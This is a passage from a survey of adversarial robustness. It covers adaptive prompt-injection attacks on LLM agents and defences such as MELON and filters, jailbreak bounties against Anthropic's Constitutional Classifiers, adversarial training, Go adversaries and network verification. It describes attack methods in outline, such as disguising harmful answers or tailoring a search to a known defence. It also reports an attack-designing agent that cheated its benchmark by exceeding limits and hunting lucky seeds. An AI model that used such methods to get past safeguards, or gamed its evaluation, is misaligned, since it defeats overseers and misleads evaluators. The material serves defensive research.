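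The 1% figure overstates how well the defences work, though. It seems to come from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which had already been trained against injections and let through only 5% of the ready-made attacks on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ready-made attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting. Running even the fixed test on an ordinary model would have shown that Spotlighting did very little.

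The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the ready-made attack never worked, and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence. When one of the seven tested defences was added, the search's success rate ranged from 47% (Spotlighting) to 81% (Protect AI). The researchers expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't try one.

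Two of the filters blocked a lot of legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard's 71% is the best result among the filters, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. PromptGuard left the agent nearly as useful but stopped almost no attacks.

MELON illustrates what an attacker gains from knowing the defence. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the data, not the user. Without any information about MELON, the search still got past it 76% of the time because it happened to find attacks that worked only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the search a description of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the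 time.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of the scenarios. These systems settle the sequence of actions before the model reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add a new action. This also means they can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. The twelve defences that failed try to make a model resist bad instructions, so their failure is little evidence about systems that fix the actions in advance.

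### People against the search

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They worked on the same kinds of AgentDojo scenario and tried again after seeing how the agent responded. At least one participant beat each challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%.

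This comparison is between a crowd of people and a single run of an algorithm. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results also varied a lot from run to run, so running it several times per scenario would probably have narrowed its gap with the crowd. The contest took place in 2025, and newer models may well be better attackers.

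Recording only whether anyone succeeded also leaves out how often people failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON, compared with 11.1% on the same task without the defence. Part of this apparent benefit could reflect who attempted which challenge, or how much practice they had. Such differences must explain why, in the same contest, the success rate per submission against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard protecting it, since a filter can only block things.

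### Adapting, or just trying more often?

Several months before Nasr and colleagues' work, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defences against prompt injection, with a success rate above 50% against each, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of the untrusted text, and further training. The attackers had white-box access and used gradients to optimise a string of text for each case. To get past a detector, they optimised the string both to hijack the agent and to look harmless, the same method that defeats detectors of adversarial images. One trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the optimised attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other.

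Both agents ran on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the test had 100 cases. On the Llama agent, the original attacks worked only 9% of the time with no defence, while the adaptive attacks did far better even against defences. Most of the difference probably comes from the adaptive attacks' optimised strings, which the original attacks lacked, so it isn't evidence that the defences made the agent more vulnerable.

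An adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts, so a higher success rate could reflect the number of attempts rather than the adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, separated the two effects. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model tries to get another to do something harmful, such as reveal a password or approve a bad supplier. The attacker sees every earlier response, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

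| Defending model | Attack success in round 1 | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 16.8% |

On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker that couldn't see its past attempts or the responses to them. Given 15 tries per contest, it succeeded in 0 of 36 contests, while an attacker with a memory and the same number of tries succeeded in 13 of 36. Learning from the defender accounts for the difference, at least in those scenarios. In a separate experiment, giving the defender a memory as well reduced attack success from 57% to 31%.

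They also saved 62 successful attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. This gap shows why testing a new defence on a library of old attacks can mislead. Most attacks are fitted to the model they were developed on, so a low success rate may mean only that nobody has yet developed attacks for the new target.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the difference in attack success between the first round and the fifteenth. Its designers revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which would tend to remove scenarios where the first attempt succeeds. But the success rate was still rising when the contests stopped, and the attacking models may have refused to try some strategies that a person would use.

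Simple defences helped against this more limited attacker. Adding one paragraph that told the defender to trust the original task over later additions lowered attack success from 41% to 26% across six scenarios. Successes dropped from 23 in 90 to none in the two scenarios built on fake authority, but stayed at 18 in 45 in the password scenario. Fifteen rounds is a much smaller budget than 800 queries, and zero successes in 90 contests doesn't show the weakness has gone.

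### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system has a narrower aim than most of the defences above. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers, built in four stages, that are meant to stop people from using a model to get detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

1. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to forbid and the kinds to allow. Recipes for mustard are fine, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
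2. A model without safety training generated questions and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Other programs translated and reworded these examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team added harmless material to limit false alarms.
4. They fine-tuned two language models on the result, one to judge the user's input and the other to judge the answer.

The second classifier works while the model is still writing. After every token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Training teaches it to predict the final label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) from every partial answer. The main part of the loss for an answer of T tokens is

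Σ over t = 1 to T of BCE( y, p(harmful | first t tokens) )

where BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for confident wrong predictions.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most of the forbidden questions. They argue that a novice can't build a weapon from one leaked answer, because the work has many steps and the novice can't tell when an answer is wrong. In their example, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting one at all of ten steps. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker tries each only once. A patient attacker would keep trying, so the example shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

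In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it held at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained successful answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's, no participant succeeded on more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

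An improved version was far more practical. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic, a difference that could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It reduced the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, describes a week-long public test in February 2025. In more than 300,000 chats with a guarded model, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants succeeded on all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline case.

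The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in ordinary use it could have studied suspicious accounts and patched the weakness. The classifiers still clearly failed by the test's own standard, and a crowd of volunteers defeated them in less than a week.

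### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes two main kinds of attack that got round the old design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. These tricks often made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers might find versions that weakened the model even less.

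They changed the design in three steps. First, they replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, so a disguise that makes sense only in context is easier to detect. This was more robust but used 50% more compute than the old pair. Next, they added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic and send about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because a flag only triggers a second check.

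The last step made the first check almost free. A linear probe is a simple weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes, so it needs no second model. In the final system the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the external classifier, and the decision combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination beat either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

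| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, retrained | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A "serious break" here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak.

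The reduction in compute is the best supported of these results. False refusals also fell, but the new architecture explains less of the drop than it may seem. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their retrained copy of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence of greater robustness is weaker because there were so few breaks. If the old design and the final system were equally robust, the 14 breaks across both would still favour the final system at least this strongly about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards also differed somewhat across the four systems. A bounty can also miss serious weaknesses. Participants found no jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, but expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial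 effort and automated tools.

These results are much better than those of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, but the tests differed in ways that favour Anthropic's system. Three of the four filters were small classifiers meant to recognise any injected instruction, while Anthropic fine-tuned much larger models on a few dangerous subjects. Nasr and colleagues could also use the filters' confidence scores to improve their attack. A single unauthorised action counted as a success against a filter, while a serious break of Anthropic's system required detailed answers to most of a list of questions. Some of the gap must be due to better classifiers, because the attackers in the bounties were skilled, well paid and informed about the design, but how much is unclear from these studies.

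### Why a fair test is harder than for images

By 2026, Rando and colleagues had sharpened their argument that language models make robustness harder to define, achieve and measure, and had retitled their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The tests above support most of their reasons.

The definition of a successful attack is vague, so results depend on how answers are graded. In the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, nine reports answered more than six questions by the half-detail standard, and none answered more than five by the stricter one. Many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the grading, for instance by giving very long answers that gained points through length. Automated attackers also exploit grading. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attacker found a way to raise its score that showed nothing about the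 defence.

Researchers have no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change a text input (a perturbation budget), so two groups can test the same defence against very different attackers and both call the test thorough. Rando and colleagues think no such limit would be meaningful, because a model should not give a forbidden answer to any prompt.

Automated attacks are also limited because harmfulness has no formula to differentiate. Gradient methods usually target a substitute instead, such as the probability that the model starts its reply by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. The human contest was therefore very important, because an evaluation that used only the automated search would have marked 31% of the shared scenarios as safe.

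Companies update closed models without announcing it and add layers of filters that outsiders can't inspect. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers out of the paper for security reasons. Patching a weakness within days helps a defender, but then nobody can repeat the test on the same system. Rando and colleagues worry that complexity and secrecy, while adding safety, may make it harder to tell whether a system is secure.

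They accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. The record mostly supports them, since attackers have eventually broken nearly every safeguard they studied hard. Still, "not making any progress" seems too strong for the narrow case of weapons questions. Universal jailbreaks of the old design took paid attackers an average of 27 hours each, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

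### AI agents that design attacks

The shortage of good automated attacks may not last. In *Claudini*, an agent designs attack algorithms rather than writing attack prompts itself. It reads the code and results of published algorithms, writes a new one, tests it with a fixed amount of computation, and repeats the process for about a hundred rounds.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether messages break a safety policy. On 40 weapons questions that the agent had not seen, the best published algorithm got past the safeguard 48% of the time, and the best new algorithm did so 80% of the time. Another target was the large version of MetaSecAlign. Agents developed attack algorithms by trying to make unrelated models print random tokens. The best of these algorithms then hijacked MetaSecAlign in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier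 method, even after automatic tuning.

The agents made most of their progress by combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. This means that published attacks could be made much stronger, so a defence that withstands one at its standard settings has passed only a weak test. Running a stronger test now requires mostly computing time.

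*Claudini* has limits as a standard. Its algorithms need white-box access, so only the companies that own closed models can use them directly on those models. It compares the new algorithms only with other algorithms, not with human attackers, who were ahead of algorithms in 2025. The agents also need supervision, because one began to cheat when it ran out of real improvements. It lengthened its attack beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its score on the training question but not on the unseen ones. A tester who hadn't held some questions back would have mistaken the cheating for progress.

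## Has training against attacks produced real robustness?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, has made image classifiers more robust, though mostly against the kind of attack they were trained on. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% for the first such model to 74% in 2024, and was unchanged as of April 2026. In Go and in language models, where attackers have more freedom, defenders have found it harder to keep their gains.

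### How the training works

Mądry and colleagues turned the two-move game between defender and attacker into a training procedure.

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Attack each picture within the budget by projected gradient descent, using the network as it currently stands.
3. Replace the pictures with the attacked versions and keep the original labels.
4. Compute how the loss on the attacked pictures depends on each weight, and adjust the weights to lower it.
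5. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed and the worst inputs may have changed with it.

The attack approximates the inner maximum in the defender's problem, and the weight update works on the outer minimum. The update treats the attacked picture as fixed, even though a different network would face a different worst attack. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this. If δ* is the worst permitted change, then

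∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that training uses the worst possible change to the input, but projected gradient descent finds only a good candidate for that change. If the training attack is too weak, the network may learn to resist that attack but few others.

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training comes from generating the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic for a typical modern setup. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network, one to run the pictures forward and two for the backward pass. A ten-step attack takes 20, because each step needs a forward pass and a gradient for the picture. Processing the clean copies and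 updating the weights takes another 7, which brings the whole step to 27 forward passes, nine times the usual amount.

Mądry and colleagues found that a network also needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. It has to keep a box of possible pictures around each training example on the right side of the decision boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating only the examples.

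### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry and records a lower accuracy under attack if a better attack finds one. The table shows the main advances on CIFAR-10. All the networks are WideResNets, a common type of image classifier, and "34-10" means 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic version.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
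|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | new loss function | 34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | extra unlabelled photographs | 28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | larger network, extra photographs | 70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic pictures instead | 70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic pictures | 70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
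| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures, larger network | 94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

TRADES, the new loss function of 2019, has one term for mistakes on the clean picture and another for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked copies. TRADES probably deserves less credit than the table suggests, because a 2020 entry reached 53.4% mainly by stopping the original kind of training before the network overfitted.

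Most of the leaderboard's rows differ in several ways, but some allow closer comparisons. Extra photographs seem to have helped most. In 2020 the 70-16 network had a robust accuracy of 57.1% without them and 65.9% with them. Size mattered less, since the smaller 28-10 network reached 62.8% with extra photographs. Weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average taken during training, accompanied a gain of about one point between two 2021 entries that used the same network.

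The synthetic pictures come from image generators, and their quality matters as well as their number. The 2023 entry used half as many pictures as the 2021 entry and did better. This pattern fits proofs that, for some simple cases, robust classification needs far more data than ordinary classification.

The table leaves out MeanSparse, which has a higher AutoAttack score. MeanSparse adds a filter to an adversarially trained network to block small variations in the network's internal activity. On the 2024 network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. But an attack that used a smooth substitute for the filter's gradient lowered accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the unfiltered network's score. On an older network, the filter seemed to add one percentage point, but the adapted attack lowered accuracy by three. The filter therefore shows no sign of having added robustness,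 and its apparent gains came from a milder form of the gradient masking that undermined many earlier defences.

Attacks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, are usually given a budget half as large, 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top ImageNet leaderboard entry with a robust accuracy of 62.1% and a clean accuracy of 78.8%. It too uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, so that figure may be too high. The previous best was 59.6%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of about 71% for a network with roughly a billion parameters, trained on a web-scale collection of pictures. That result isn't on the leaderboard, whose newest models on any dataset date from 2024.

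### How much more could scale buy?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For a hypothetical generator whose pictures are statistically identical to real ones, they obtained

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but nothing shrinks the 0.48. They convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, roughly accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × L, so the best possible loss corresponds to about 90%. A second formula, which also fitted their results well, has a floor of 0.52, or about 87% by the same conversion. With one of the real generators available in 2024, the first formula's floor is 0.56, or about 84%.

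Getting near the ceiling would take an enormous amount of computing. The exponents imply that ten times more computing removes only about a quarter of the remaining excess loss, even if a developer divides it optimally between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is nearly a billion times what their best model took.

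According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one point. The formula's predictions near the ceiling deserve much less confidence, because they extrapolate many orders of magnitude from a fit to networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and assume that the training method stays the same.

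To compare the best model with people, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled it. If they had labelled every other picture in the test set correctly, their average score would have been 90.5%. The team judged that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model, such as "dog" for a horse that now looked like one. After the team removed all 727, the model's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.5%.

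So the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors, and a budget of 8/255 isn't always small enough to preserve the right label. But the close match between 90% for people and 90% for the scaling law could be a coincidence. The human figure depends on pictures built to fool one network rather than people, and attacks on a more robust network might more often change what the pictures show. The three people also made mistakes on the unattacked versions of these small, blurry pictures.

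### What the training changes inside a network

One explanation of adversarial examples is that ordinary networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that a slight change to the input can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call these patterns "non-robust features" in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. To test the idea, they built a training set of altered pictures. They took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, every picture in the set looked like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label. They then trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

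The new network classified about 63% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though its training labels were chosen at random and had no relation to the visible object. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs were labeled as one particular other class. A network that relied on the visible object would then get normal pictures consistently wrong, yet accuracy was still about 44%. The new network must have learned from the faint alterations. Because what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs, the alterations were not meaningless quirks of the first network.

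On this account, adversarial training works by making non-robust features useless. The attacker can reverse them during training, so the network has to rely on patterns that survive the attack. This would explain much of the loss in clean accuracy, since the network gives up information that was predictive. But the account can't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network without adding or removing any predictive pattern in the data.

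A newer account looks for the cause in how networks store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the observation that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. It usually does little harm because only a few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, all pushing the same target feature:

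false activation of the target = Σ δᵢ × εᵢ

where δᵢ is how strongly the attacker activates feature i and εᵢ is its overlap with the target. Suppose 99 other features each overlap with the target by 0.2. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.01, which the network can learn to ignore. Activating all 99 adds about 1, as much as if the target feature were really present. It is the same arithmetic that lets thousands of tiny pixel changes add up in a linear classifier.

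Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them in, and vulnerability generally rose. When they trained the networks on attacks, the overlap fell, and robust networks had about half the average interference of ordinary ones. In ResNet-18, a real image network, they could measure overlap only indirectly, by training a second network to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a small number of features. The second network did this more accurately for robust versions of ResNet-18. Less overlap would produce that result, but so might activity that varies in fewer ways.

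The evidence that overlap between features is one cause of vulnerability is good in the artificial networks and much weaker in real ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes from its experiments that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but does not conclude that it is necessary. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds that a formula for the attack doesn't by itself show that superposition is the source of the weakness.

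The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Gorton and Lewis read the experiment with wrong labels as evidence that an attack carries traces of many useful features that happen to overlap with the target. Ilyas and colleagues would say that it carries faint but real evidence for the target class. Either way, the second network has something useful to learn. Both accounts also predict that robustness reduces accuracy, in one case because the network discards information and in the other because it can store less, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which is right.

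### Outside the training budget

Adversarial training constrains the network only near its training pictures, and only for the changes the training attack could make. A network trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 has not trained on the large changes to a few values that an L2 budget of 0.5 allows. Some protection can still carry over to other attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the network's first step, which cuts a picture into patches, with a stack of convolutions, which scan the picture with small overlapping filters. This improved robustness to the L-infinity attacks used in training, and improved it more against two kinds not used in training, L2 attacks and L1 attacks (which limit the total size of the changes).

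Even robust networks classify images that look unlike natural pictures very differently from people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it saw, for example, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of a class vary in only about 20. They argue that a set of images that varies in so many dimensions must pass close to every picture, so a small change can move any picture into the set. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the most robust ones confidently recognized objects in vast numbers of images where no person would.

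The correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. The search stops as soon as the network's confidence is high enough. For a fragile network, that happens close to the random noise where the search began, so the results keep the noise's enormous variety. A high dimension may therefore partly measure the same fragility.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared classifiers with people more directly. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

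The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one must match the person. That figure therefore counts less against them than it seems to, but none of the four stood out as closer to human judgement. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, compared with 81% agreement between two people. Among them, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement.

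### The price in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models had lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same architecture, by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure comes from only ten models. The average gaps are much larger, up to 29 points, when robust models are compared with the best ordinary classifier of any kind, but those gaps include differences in architecture and training data unrelated to robustness.

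The newest models lose less clean accuracy, partly because they train on much more data. On RobustBench, an ordinary 28-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.8%, and a robust one trained with 20 million synthetic pictures has 92.4%, though the ordinary network did not have the extra pictures. Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier also recovers some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, one such combination, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, compared with 93.3% and 70.7% for a robust 70-16 network alone. Whether the gain in clean accuracy justifies the loss in robust accuracy depends on how often people attack the system.

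### Training against attacks in Go

In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games with KataGo playing at superhuman settings. The adversary was a poor player by normal standards. It won mainly by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it before KataGo responded to the threat. The attack worked even though robustness seems much easier to achieve in Go, where the rules limit what an attacker can do, nobody disputes who won, and the best programs play far better than any person.

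*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on hand-built positions containing the ring attack. The second alternated, over many rounds, between training a new adversary and training the program to beat it. The third replaced the network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the original architecture. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program in most games.

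Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle the versions in their training games without learning the general principle. This is a bad sign for defences that patch one attack at a time, because the designers knew which weakness to fix and could generate many examples of it. Go programs may still be made robust. Tseng and colleagues thought more varied attacks in training might help, and in image classification it took years and larger datasets to get from 44% to 74%.

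### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger language models are more robust by attacking models of many sizes on classification tasks such as spam detection. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples for the same improvement but more computation overall, because each example took much more computation to process. Using more computation for the attack steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models.

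A model can also use more computation for each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI let the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini think for longer while under attack. On many tasks, including arithmetic problems with distracting text and web pages with hidden instructions, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training for these tasks.

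Those tasks have a clear right answer, and more reasoning can help a model find it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help when attackers exploited ambiguity in the rules about what to refuse, because a model can reason at length and still conclude that a cleverly framed request is allowed. Attackers could also target the reasoning by getting the model to do less of it or to waste it on something unproductive.

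Attacked pictures are another difficult case, because reasoning may not help if the model misperceives the picture. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this with InternVL 3.5, an open model that takes both pictures and text. One version had extra training to keep its internal representation of a picture stable under attack. The experimenters made each version use a set number of reasoning tokens before naming the object in an attacked picture. Longer reasoning helped the original model little, but gave the version with extra training a significant further gain. At least for pictures, longer reasoning seems to work best when combined with adversarial training rather than as a replacement for it.

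## Can robustness be proved?

Someone may still find a better attack on an adversarially trained network that does well in tests. A certificate is a proof that rules this out for a stated attacker. Researchers can now produce certificates for many image classifiers, but networks that allow such proofs are much less accurate. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, leading provable networks have a certified accuracy (the share of test pictures they classify correctly with a certificate) of about 35%. The best adversarially trained network scores 74% against the attacks tried so far. For language models, the strongest guarantees so far come from the software around the model.

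### A proof by hand

A verifier computes limits on the network's output over the whole set of permitted inputs, rather than trying attacks one at a time. If those limits guarantee that the correct label scores highest for every input in the set, no attack within the set can succeed.

A very small network shows how this works. It has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. It has two neurons of the common type called ReLU, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

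h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, x)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4

The classifier is right as long as the score is positive. When x is positive, the score is 2x − x + 0.4, or x + 0.4. Otherwise both neurons output zero and the score is 0.4. So the lowest possible score is 0.4, and no attack works.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method of verification, pushes the range of inputs through the network one layer at a time.

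1. x lies between −1 and 1, so 2x lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest score combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6.

A negative bound doesn't prove that the network is robust or that it isn't. The bound became loose in step 3, which combined an h₁ of 0 with an h₂ of 1. The first requires x to be zero or less and the second requires x to be 1, so no single input produces both. Step 3 treated the two intervals as independent, although both neurons depend on the same x. Each further layer allows more impossible combinations, and in a deep network the intervals usually become too wide to be useful unless training has kept them narrow.

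### Straight lines and separate cases

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then for any slope α from 0 to 1

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the small network this gives h₁ ≥ 2αx and h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2, so

score ≥ 2αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.4 = (2α − 0.5)x − 0.1

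The verifier can choose α. With α = 0 the lowest value is −0.6, no better than before, and with α = 1 it is −1.6. With α = 0.25, x cancels out and the bound is −0.1 everywhere, which is much closer to the truth but still not a proof.

Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If x is at least zero, both neurons are active and the score is x + 0.4. If x is below zero, both are inactive and the score is 0.4. The score is therefore positive for every input.

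*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, does the same for networks with millions of weights. The α part adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound. When the bound is too weak, the verifier picks a neuron, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each separately. It drops the cases it has proved safe and splits the others again. This search is called branch and bound. The β part builds each case's assumptions into its bound.

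Dropping cases early makes the method practical, but in the worst case each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so thirty can produce more than a billion. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can avoid this kind of growth on every network.

A finished proof guarantees that, for one network, one input and one budget, no permitted change alters the label. It does not guarantee that the label is correct. If the network labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the verifier may prove that it also labels every picture within the budget as a dog.

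### The 2026 verification competition

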